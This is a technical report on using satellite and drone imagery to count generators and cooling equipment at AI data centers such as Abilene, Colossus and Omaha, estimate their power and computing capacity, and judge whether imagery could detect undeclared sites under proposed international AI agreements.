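TowerScout's training set contained more than 7,000 labeled towers from several cities. Data center turbines are concentrated at a few sites, and training on dozens of nearly identical machines in one yard improves a detector much less than training on the same number spread over many yards. The test score will also be too high if images of the same site are in both the training and test sets, so the test set should consist of whole sites that the detector has never processed.

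Developers could add training images from other places with similar machines, such as small gas power stations, compressor stations and hospitals with backup diesels. They could also paste pictures of generators onto new backgrounds. This helped only a little in a wind-turbine project at Duke University (2022), where artificial images raised precision from 81.3% to 83.1% and left recall almost unchanged.

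Retraining the detector on its mistakes may help more. Robinson and colleagues ran an early model on new areas, found its false detections by eye and added them to the training data as negative examples. This and a filter for false detections raised the precision of their wind-turbine model from 59.6% to 90.8%. For generators, the most useful negative examples would be batteries, parked trailers and chillers.

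The team also removed solar training labels that the model could not learn to match, assuming they were wrong. This is reasonable for a large public map with many errors, but in a small set of labels it could remove correct examples of a rare machine, such as the only turbine with a rectangular stack.

### Human review and permit counts

For one site with 30 generators, a person can count the machines in a few minutes and has little need for a detector. A detector saves time when there are hundreds of sites or a new image every week, and people can then check a sample of its work. To estimate precision, they check whether a random selection of boxes is correct. To estimate recall, they have to search complete images themselves, because checking boxes will never turn up a machine without one. The corrected total is:

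Corrected count = number of boxes × precision ÷ recall

In the earlier example, this gives 28.4 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 30. But the correction works only on average. If the detector missed a whole row and drew 21.4 boxes, the corrected count would be about 23, still seven too low.

Reviewers also have to check more sites when errors are correlated. If they check 300 generators and the errors are independent, they can measure a recall of 90% to within about 1.7 percentage points (one standard error). If the generators are in rows of ten and errors within a row have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 generators provide only as much information as 55 independent ones, and the standard error is about 4 points.

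Reviewers also get tired and make mistakes. *Strategies for Identifying Cooling Towers*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, warns about eye strain and suggests marking uncertain objects as "possible" or "probable". For generators, this would give a range, such as 26 probable and 4 possible machines, which shows uncertainty that a single number leaves out. Two people should also count some of the sites separately, since the four epidemiologists' totals differed by more than 100.

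Permits are a less reliable check because they don't always cover every machine. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) notes that regulators can treat on-site turbines as temporary, even though the company that leases out one such fleet spreads the turbines' cost over 25 years. The permit for SpaceXAI's plant in Southaven covers 41 turbines, but *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports 69 by August 2026. If an analyst compared a detector's count with the permit, a detector that found all 69 would seem to have counted 28 too many.

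The detector's count and the total it is checked against must also come from the same date. An accurate count from mid-May, when Cleanview found 59 turbines, would appear to miss ten when compared with the August total of 69. Equipment on the turbines may also have changed. By late July, 14 of them had catalytic equipment to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, which can add a large housing beside the turbine. A detector trained on earlier images might miss those 14 or count each housing as another turbine.

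## How many megawatts do the counted machines represent?

Multiplying the number of generators by their rated output gives a site's installed capacity. For the gas plant in Abilene, Texas, this comes within about 5% of the permitted figure if the analyst recognizes the right class of turbine, but choosing the wrong model can more than double the estimate. Installed capacity is also a poor guide to computing capacity, because many sites draw grid power as well. Analysts can also estimate how much power the computing halls can use by looking at the cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects its cooling-based estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

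### Rated outputs

For a site with more than one model of generator, the calculation is a sum:

Installed capacity = (units of model A × output of A) + (units of model B × output of B) + …

Most of the outputs in the table below come from manufacturers' data sheets. The output of the mobile Siemens turbine is from Siemens' *SGT-A45 SGT-750 Gas Turbines* (2018). Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) reports a permit for 206 gas generators totaling 519 MW at a data center outside San Antonio, and the figure for small gas engines is the average of these.

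| Machine | Type | Rated output | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar SMT60 | turbine on a trailer | 5 MW | no figure |
| Solar SMT-130 | turbine on a trailer | 16 MW | somewhat longer than the Titan 130 |
| Solar Titan 130 | turbine | 16.5 MW | 14.0 × 3.2 m |
| Solar Titan 250 | turbine | 23.1 MW | same footprint as the Titan 130 |
| Solar Titan 350 | turbine | 34 or 38 MW | no figure |
| GE Vernova TM2500 | turbine on trailers | 34.5 to 37 MW | 27.9 × 3.0 m, 8.2 m high |
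| GE Vernova LM2500XPRESS | turbine in modules | 34.5 to 36.3 MW | 28.5 × 3.0 m, 8.2 m high |
| Siemens SGT-A45 | turbine on three trailers | 44 MW | no figure |
| Jenbacher J624 | gas engine | 4.5 MW | often indoors |
| Small gas engine | engine in a container | about 2.5 MW | typically 12.2 × 2.4 m |
| Large backup diesel | engine in a container | 2 to 3 MW | 12.2 × 2.4 m or more |

A TM2500 is twice as long as a Titan 130, so an analyst should be able to tell them apart in a sharp image. A TM2500 and an LM2500XPRESS are almost the same size, but confusing them hardly changes the megawatt estimate because their outputs are also almost the same.

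The Titan 250 is harder to identify. Solar Turbines' *Titan 250* advertises 50% more power "in the same footprint as the Titan 130". The difference is 40% by the company's current ratings, so a row of twelve could total 198 MW if they are Titan 130s or 277 MW if they are Titan 250s. Capacity can be uncertain even when the model is known, because Solar Turbines sells the Titan 350 in 34 MW and 38 MW versions.

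The grid's frequency also affects the rating. GE's older fact sheet, *TM2500* (2021), lists 34.6 MW for 50 Hz grids and 37.0 MW for 60 Hz grids, such as those in the United States.

### A wrong model matters more than a wrong count

Misidentifying the turbine model can cause a larger error than miscounting the turbines. Fifteen trailer-mounted turbines have an installed capacity of 240 MW if they are 16 MW machines and 525 MW if they are 35 MW machines. An analyst who correctly identified them as 16 MW machines would have to count 33 instead of 15 to make an error that large. Missing two of the 15 would lower the estimate only to 208 MW.

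SemiAnalysis apparently made this kind of error in Southaven, where mistaking seven 16.5 MW turbines for 35 MW machines would raise the estimated total from 116 MW to 245 MW.

A small miscount matters less at an engine plant than at a turbine plant because each engine supplies a small share of the total. At the site outside San Antonio, overlooking a row of ten generators would lower the estimate by about 25 MW, or 5%. Overlooking a single turbine in Abilene would lower that site's estimate by about 10%. But misidentifying the engine model can still cause a large error. If an analyst took the San Antonio engines for 4.5 MW Jenbachers, the estimate would rise from 519 MW to 927 MW.

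### Testing the method in Abilene

In the images Epoch AI reviewed, five turbines were in place in Abilene on September 26, 2025, and five more were under construction. The plant looked complete by March 24, 2026. An analyst with only the images and the table above might assume all ten were LM2500XPRESS units and estimate 345 to 363 MW. Ten of the larger Titan 350s would total 380 MW.

The plant has both models. Meszaros's *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (2025), a file of permit documents that uses the plant's official name, lists five Titan 350s at 38 MW each and five LM2500s at 34.1 MW each. The total is 190 + 170.5 = 360.5 MW, so a guess that all ten were the same model would be off by about 5%.

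Abilene is an easy test, however, because its two turbine models have similar outputs. If the five Titan 350s had been Titan 130s, the plant's capacity would be 253 MW, and an analyst who assumed ten LM2500XPRESS units would overestimate it by at least 36%.

Documents can also give a misleading capacity. A site plan from December 2024, in the same file, shows six turbines of each model, which would total 433 MW. Cleanview puts the Titan 350s at 180 MW instead of 190. It also suggests that most or all of the 29 LM2500XPRESS units Crusoe ordered could be for Abilene, which would bring the plant to nearly 1.2 GW. GE Vernova says only that the order is for Crusoe's data centers, and the finished plant had five of the units.

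Crusoe wants a much larger plant. The developers have applied for 41 more turbines, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists 1,398 MW of additional gas capacity as not yet under construction, which works out to 34.1 MW per turbine. These turbines belong in a separate column for planned capacity until images show them on the ground.

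### Heat, altitude and spares

A plant can rarely deliver its full installed capacity on a summer afternoon. Manufacturers rate turbines at 15 °C and sea level. A turbine takes in a roughly fixed volume of air, and hot or thin air contains less mass, so the turbine burns less fuel and produces less power. GE Vernova's ratings also don't subtract the power used by the plant's auxiliary equipment, so slightly less is available to the data center.

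GE's fact sheet lists the TM2500's output at 30 °C as 32 MW. That is 8% below the 50 Hz version's rating or 14% below the 60 Hz version's, and it is unclear from the sheet which version the figure describes. Some turbines can avoid this loss. For example, Siemens offers water injection that keeps the SGT-A45's output at 44 MW until the air reaches almost 40 °C.

Output falls with altitude, roughly in proportion to air pressure. The loss is about 6% in Abilene, at 520 m above sea level, and about 13% at 1,200 m. Turbocharged piston engines usually lose less.

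Operators also need spare machines for maintenance and breakdowns. **Firm power** is the output a plant can still supply with one or more of its largest units out of service. For Abilene on a hot afternoon, assuming a 10% loss from heat and one turbine out, the calculation is:

1. The installed capacity is 360.5 MW.
2. Altitude reduces it to 0.94 × 360.5 = 339 MW.
3. Heat reduces it to 0.90 × 339 = 305 MW.
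4. One Titan 350 supplies 38 × 0.94 × 0.90 = 32 MW in these conditions, so the other nine turbines supply 273 MW.

If two Titan 350s were out of service, the plant could supply 241 MW, or two thirds of its installed capacity. The estimate of output lost to heat is the least certain step because it is based on a different turbine, and Abilene is often hotter than 30 °C in summer. If the 34.1 MW rating in the permit file already allows for local conditions, the result is somewhat too low.

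The site plan connects the GE turbines to Building 1 and the Solar turbines to Building 2. Epoch AI estimates that each building needs 147 MW at peak, or 294 MW for both. The plant's installed capacity is well above that total, but its firm power of 273 MW is slightly below it.

### Why backup diesels mislead

Counting backup diesels can make a site seem too large or too small. Abilene has 62 of them, which can produce 2 to 3 MW each and about 170 MW in total. Adding that to the gas plant would give 530 MW, but the diesels are for emergencies. According to the permit application, none of them is expected to run more than 150 hours a year, which is less than 2% of the time.

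Diesel generators can indicate how much power a site uses, because operators have often installed enough of them to run the whole data center. Epoch AI uses permits for backup generators this way, but warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, especially at the largest AI data centers. In Abilene, an estimate based on the diesels would be far too low, because they could supply only about a seventh of the 1.2 GW that the campus needs at peak.

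One reason may be that the gas turbines are also backup, as Crusoe says. However, the original application said they were for "primary and backup power", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*. A later application would allow each of the five GE turbines to burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year, according to *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, a notice from the Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ. That would keep them running if the gas supply failed.

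At an ordinary data center, the error is more likely to be an overestimate because operators install spare generators. At 3 MW each, the 33 diesel generators planned for the 80 MW Walsh site in California would total 99 MW.

Diesel generators can also be installed long before the computers. At Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, Building 3 had all its backup generators in place by October 21, 2025. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the building began operating around the end of June 2026, eight months later.

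Databases can count the same diesels twice. Global Energy Monitor lists 190.9 MW of planned diesel capacity in Abilene, while Floodlight reports an application for 18 more generators. At 3 MW each, those 18 would total only 54 MW. The 190.9 MW figure is exactly 21 MW more than the capacity of the 62 existing diesels, so it probably includes the existing diesels.

### Epoch AI's cooling model

A data hall's cooling equipment limits how much computing the hall can do. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model's inputs are the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area of each unit. For an air-cooled chiller, the model needs only the number of fans.

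The model gives the capacity of one cooling unit. Two formulas convert this to electricity:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

**PUE** (power usage effectiveness) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. PUE is often averaged over a year, but Epoch AI uses the ratio at peak, which is higher because cooling takes more power on hot days. By default, it assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

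The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI's published method does not give a standard value for it, but other figures suggest about 1.1. According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, cooling typically takes 60% to 80% of the electricity not used for computing. At a peak PUE of 1.4, each megawatt of IT power comes with 0.4 MW of other use. The 20% to 40% of this not used for cooling is 0.08 to 0.16 MW, most of which becomes heat indoors.

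Colossus 2 in Memphis is a useful example because its owner later published figures. Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers there in September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. SemiAnalysis had counted 119 in August and reached nearly the same total. Treating the 200 MW as cooling capacity, the formulas give:

1. IT power is 200 ÷ 1.1 = 182 MW.
2. Facility power is 182 × 1.4 = 255 MW.

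SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing put the first group of chips at about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW. Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as server power alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the IT power to 239 MW. The estimate from the chillers is about a quarter lower, perhaps because more chillers arrived between the September image and October 19, when Epoch AI believes the chips were running. SemiAnalysis had calculated that the chillers could support roughly 110,000 of these processors, the same number as in the filing.

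### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

The seven cooling towers at one of Google's buildings in Omaha have 14 fans in all. From their number and diameter (5.5 m), Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which Epoch AI converts to heat with standard industry figures:

1. A cooling-tower "ton" corresponds to 3 gallons a minute, so the flow is 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons.
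2. Each ton removes 4.396 kW of heat, so the towers remove 48,160 × 4.396 = 211,700 kW, or 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%. But the permit gives only the flow of water, and converting that to heat assumes that the water cools by about 5.6 °C in the tower. If it cooled by 8 °C, the same flow would carry 305 MW. The match is good evidence that the model can estimate a tower's nominal size from its fans.

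The towers' cooling capacity is weaker evidence about the computers inside. Epoch AI currently estimates that each Omaha building has 79 MW of IT power, or about 95 MW including overhead at a peak PUE of 1.2. The towers could remove more than twice that much heat. With an overhead of 1.1, the cooling formula would give 191 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's entry for the site does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for the most humid days of the year, or the 79 MW estimate may be too low.

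### How accurate is the model?

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

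Those results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI adjusted it partly to fit the same reference data. The more cautious figure is that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the 80% range would then be 71 to 140 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range would be about 60 to 167 MW.

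The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which lack visible fans.

### The mistake at Fairwater

The model's worst known failure was at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates Building 1 at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter as much.

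Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. If they all serve Building 1, each supports about 2.1 MW of IT power. The slightly smaller fans in Omaha have a nominal capacity of 15 MW each, about seven times as much. Most of the difference comes from evaporation, which lets each kilogram of air carry away several times as much heat. Omaha's apparent spare capacity may also explain some of it.

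Counting the fans more carefully would not have prevented the error, but an analyst can reduce the risk by comparing the result with the size of the building, as Epoch AI did. Another check is to look for water vapor, which a working cooling tower often gives off and a dry cooler never does.

Other evidence supports the lower figure. In online notes on the site, Lockwood identifies Fairwater as a 450 MW project that Microsoft was building in the same town. Multiplying Epoch AI's 369 MW by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 443 MW. However, the two numbers may come from the same disclosures, and Epoch AI does not list the cooling model among its sources for the site.

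Estimates for the whole campus have also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW from four buildings and called the estimate more speculative than most. By July 2026, the projection was 2.3 GW of IT power from eleven buildings. Epoch AI still uses the cooling model for Fairwater's sister site near Atlanta, along with drone images and company disclosures. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates 636 MW of IT power for that site.

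### Combining sources in Abilene

Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power for each building in Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from companies' statements about power, and others from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

Public figures are enough to reconstruct several estimates of this kind, though they may not be the same six:

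| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| IT power reported by Crusoe | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Number of chips | 50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.4 | 146 MW |
| Total for the campus | 1.2 GW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Gas turbines for Buildings 1 and 2 | 360.5 MW ÷ 2 | 180 MW |

In the second row, 1.2 kW is the rated power of one Nvidia chip, and 1.74 is Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the server and other computing equipment. The turbines give the highest figure, as expected if the plant has spare capacity.

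The agreement between the first three rows is weaker evidence than it looks because they may share errors. The first two use the same PUE, and both would fall to about 125 MW if the true peak PUE were 1.2. The campus total may come from the same company figures. An estimate from the cooling equipment is a more useful check because a mistake in a company's statement would not affect it.

Analysts also need to know whether a company is reporting IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI notes that figures for OpenAI's Stargate sites can mean either. For example, the 1.4 GW that Vantage reports for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is IT power. Epoch AI estimates the facility total at about 2 GW because the site uses dry cooling in a hot climate. For data centers in general, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical ratio of facility power to IT power of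 1.3.

### When generating and cooling capacity differ

If a site's cooling equipment could support much more power than its generators supply, the site usually has another source of electricity. At Colossus 1, Epoch AI estimates 340 MW of IT power, or 476 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.4. The site's 12 turbines can supply only 198 MW. By Cleanview's count, the substations add 300 MW from the grid, which brings the total to 498 MW. That is 22 MW more than the estimated demand, or slightly more than one turbine's output. An analyst who considered only the turbines would have put the IT power at about 141 MW, well under half of Epoch AI's estimate.

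The site's 119 batteries, with a capacity of roughly 120 MW, do not belong in this total. They can cover a short peak or interruption, but they have to recharge from the turbines or the grid.

The opposite gap, with more generating than cooling capacity, could mean spare generators or halls still waiting for their coolers. In January 2026, images of Colossus 2 suggested only 350 MW of cooling capacity, although the company's claims implied a gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI counted 239 MW of IT power as operating at the time because the new coolers were not yet finished. By mid-June, Epoch AI put the site at 946 MW.

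The June figure comes from SpaceX's filing, and both physical methods roughly support it. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. The two methods tend to fail for different reasons, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two counts of the same turbines would be. But this was not a blind test, because Epoch AI already had the filing's figures.

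In Abilene, the turbines' full capacity exceeded demand at first but fell short of it as the campus grew. In late September 2025, the only operating building needed about 147 MW, less than half of what the ten turbines would supply once complete. Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings were operating by November 2026, when the turbines could supply less than a third of the buildings' peak demand. Analysts should therefore compare generators and coolers as they stood on the same date.

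A gap can also show that a site is using less power than its equipment allows. Epoch AI considered Abilene's first 200 MW substation large enough for Buildings 1 and 2, but it estimates that they need 294 MW at full load, including 206 MW for IT. Supplying the other 94 MW would take about three turbines, and SynMax saw only one with visible exhaust in late 2025. The buildings may have been running below full load, or part of a second, much larger substation may already have been supplying them.

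### From megawatts to computing capacity

Abilene's figures for November 2026 show how far apart the different measures can be:

| Measure | Estimate for Abilene |
|---|---|
| Installed capacity of the gas plant | 360.5 MW |
| IT power | 824 MW |
| Facility power at peak | about 1.2 GW |
| Actual use | no public figure |
| Computing capacity | about 1.02 million H100-equivalents |

The IT power is the maximum the computing equipment can draw, not its average draw. If the servers in a building with 103 MW of IT power were running at 70% of their maximum, they would be using about 72 MW. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running, but an exact figure for its power use would have to come from electricity meters or fuel records.

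Computing capacity also depends on the chips. Where Epoch AI does not know the number of chips, it estimates it from the IT power and then converts the result to H100-equivalents:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × allowance for other equipment)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The last number is the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which AI developers often use for training. For one building in Abilene, 103 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) gives about 49,000 chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the building has the equivalent of about 125,000 H100s. Epoch AI's own figure is 127,000.

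The type of chip is usually impossible to see from above. Epoch AI infers it from which chips the owner had recently acquired, assuming that they go into service about three months after their sale. In Omaha, it assigns every building the same 79 MW of IT power, but the computing capacity varies widely:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power |
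|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | about 500 |
| Building 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | about 600 |
| Building 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | about 1,400 |
| Building 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | about 5,100 |

By these estimates, Building 3 has almost three times the computing capacity of Building 1 for the same power, and Building 5 would have ten times as much. Google could also replace the chips in Building 1 without changing the towers or generators outside. An estimate in megawatts could then still be accurate, but an estimate of computing capacity based on the old chips could be several times too low.

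## Could imagery find a site that nobody has declared?

The estimates for Abilene, Memphis and Omaha all started from a known address. Without one, satellite images could probably reveal a new campus of 100 MW or more by the time it started running, but only if someone searched the whole country regularly and could rule out warehouses, factories and bitcoin mines with little effort. Nobody appears to have published such a search. Data centers below about 10 MW would mostly look like ordinary buildings.

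### Confirming a site and searching for one

An analyst searching a country for undeclared sites has to rule out nearly every building in it, while confirming a suspected site only requires checking one place for the expected equipment.

Epoch AI mostly learns of data centers from company announcements, news, other databases and social media, then uses images to fill in the details. For example, after a New York Times report alerted its researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they looked over Madison County in Google Earth. They found a large area of newly cleared land and recognized the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They found the site by searching images, but they searched only one county and already knew the owner and the building design. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus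 data center, so the land around known sites may be a good place to look for others.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic. FAS studied a 100 MW project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024. An image from May 3 of that year showed two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but nothing that pointed to a data center. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road.

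Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. FAS describes a construction sequence in which cooling equipment and substations come after the foundations, steel frame, roof and walls, just before commissioning. At Ajman, workers were still installing the roof in November 2025, 18 months after the first image. Analysts searching imagery could therefore notice a large construction site more than a year before anyone could tell from above what it was for.

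### What verification proposals ask of satellites

Several proposed international agreements would limit or monitor the training of powerful AI models, and their proponents want a way to catch countries that cheat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them. Six include satellites, five aircraft or drones, and seven on-site inspectors.

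Unlike drones, satellites need no permission from the country below. The drone flights that showed which machines were running in Texas and New Jersey would be impossible in a country that refused access to its airspace.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate both visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible and estimate that they could be put to use in less than a year. The rating means only that they know of no major technical obstacle. It assumes political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They also warn that satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and that it may be hard to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

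They suggest using infrared to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips run constantly. This is unlikely to work on roofs, whose temperature depends mostly on the sun, or on coolers, which warm and cool with the outside air. A more promising sign is a bank of coolers that is warmer than its surroundings night after night.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give satellites a smaller role. They propose six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement, most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. If inspections are available, an image only has to justify a visit, not prove a violation.

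In late 2024, Konstantin Pilz and one of the authors, Lennart Heim, had already argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because they reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power consumption. FAS replies that images can still verify construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity. For instance, Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

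Both sides are largely right. Epoch AI's cooling model has since weakened the objection about power, at least for capacity, but analysts still usually can't see what type of chip a site uses. The FAS reply also concerns sites that analysts already know about. FAS is about as skeptical about finding unknown sites as Heim and Pilz are about identifying chips.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. A list of data centers would consist mostly of sites without AI chips, and it would include some that governments consider secret. Developers can also spread one training run over several data centers, as Google has done, so an agreement might have to cover clusters of only 5,000 chips. Such a cluster draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

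### Clymer's classifier and the 10 MW limit

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released a classifier that distinguishes data centers from other buildings in satellite images. It provides the main evidence on the smallest data centers that such images can reveal. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

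Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, which they equate to 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis, and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort or by intelligence agencies.

The sample is too small to establish a size limit for detection. The paper doesn't report how many sites above 10 MW it contained. If there were 20, a classifier that finds only 86% of large sites would have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding them all. The four misses among small sites are even weaker evidence, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would have a 1 in 16 chance of missing four in a row. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's performance might start to fall anywhere in that range.

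Koopmanschap and Barten also offer a physical reason for a limit near 10 MW:

| Size of site | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3% of smaller ones |
| 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% of buildings |
| 0.1 MW | small outdoor condensers beside a 12 m container | packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings |

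A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. But if even 3% of a million small buildings had one, that would be 30,000 buildings. Cooling equipment is also a weaker clue at air-cooled sites. Each chiller at Colossus 2 can support about 1.65 MW, so a 10 MW site would need only about six, and a large hospital might have as many.

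The limit depends on power, so a site can fit more computing below it as chips improve. At 10 MW of IT power, a site with the chips now in Abilene would have about 12,000 H100-equivalents. With the chips that Epoch AI expects in Google's fifth Omaha building in 2028, it would have about 51,000.

The computing needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling, by a factor of three each year according to estimates cited by Scher and Thiergart. They also cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. A training run that takes 100 MW now would fit into a 10 MW site after about a year and a half.

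Most of the limits in the proposals are too low for satellites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten list three proposals that limit computing speed or the number of chips. If those limits refer to 8-bit arithmetic, monitoring or licensing would begin at 16 H100s in one proposal, about 50 in another and about 500 in the third. Two of the three also ban anything above a higher limit, equal to about 5,000 H100s in one and 50,000 in the other. Only the 50,000 limit is above the 10,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find.

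Deliberate concealment would lower the odds further, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### False alarms in a million buildings

A detector used for a search needs a very high **specificity**, the share of other buildings that it correctly ignores. Suppose a country has a million industrial buildings and 50 undeclared data centers, and a detector has 90% recall and 99% specificity:

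1. It finds 0.90 × 50 = 45 of the data centers.
2. It also flags 1% of the other buildings, which is 10,000 false alarms.
3. Only 45 of its 10,045 alarms are real, or about one in 220.

| Specificity | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 31% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 82% |

Proving a specificity that high takes a large test. A detector that raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary buildings could still have a true specificity of 99.7%, or 3,000 false alarms per million buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many ordinary buildings Clymer's classifier wrongly flagged, so its results can't show how useful it would be in a search.

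Automated searches of the whole world are possible for other kinds of site. Robinson and colleagues ran their wind and solar models on quarterly images from late 2017 to mid-2024 and estimated when each installation was built. At the precision they measured, about 34,500 of the 375,197 wind turbines detected would be false, which is tolerable in a map of that size. Large data centers are much rarer than wind turbines. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, probably an undercount. If a data center detector found 1,325 real sites and also produced 34,500 false detections, only about one detection in 27 would be correct.

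Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on how each one is checked. An analyst who spent five minutes on each image could check them all in about five months, but sending inspectors to 10,000 buildings would not be feasible.

### The cost of a staged search

The cheapest approach is to start with free images of the whole area and buy better ones only for the places that still look suspicious. Texas is a useful example because, at about 695,000 square kilometers, it is as large as many countries.

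The first stage looks for new construction in Sentinel-2 images, as Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a public webinar, proposed for data centers. A common measure of change is the vegetation index:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Healthy plants reflect far more near-infrared light than red, so the vegetation index drops sharply when builders clear a field. Because it also drops at harvest, an analyst should compare images from the same season in different years. Janosov used this kind of seasonal control in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*. A desert like the one around Ajman has little vegetation to lose, so the software would have to look for new roads and roofs.

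Suppose this stage flags 2,000 large construction sites in Texas in a year. An analyst then buys a sharp optical image of each and looks for coolers, generators and a substation. FAS puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so $500 per image is toward the low end. If 100 sites still look like data centers, two night images of each from HotSat-2 would help show which are running.

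| Stage | Area or sites | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 m pixels | all of Texas | free | computing and staff only |
| Sharp optical images | 2,000 sites | $500 each | $1 million |
| HotSat-2, two nights | 100 sites | €1,137 per image | about €230,000 |
| *For comparison:* optical images of everything | all of Texas | $15 per square kilometer | about $10 million |
| *For comparison:* HotSat-2 images of everything | 44,000 scenes | €1,137 per image | about €50 million |

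The $15 is the lowest price FAS gives, and the sharpest new images can cost several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The saving depends mostly on how many sites the first stage flags and how much each image costs in the second, optical stage. At $3,000 an image, the optical stage alone would cost $6 million.

Each stage also loses some real sites. If every stage keeps 90% of the data centers that reach it, the three together keep 73%, or 36 of the 50 in the earlier example. The thermal stage could lose more, because a finished data center that has not started up would look cold. Analysts should keep cold sites on the list and recheck them later.

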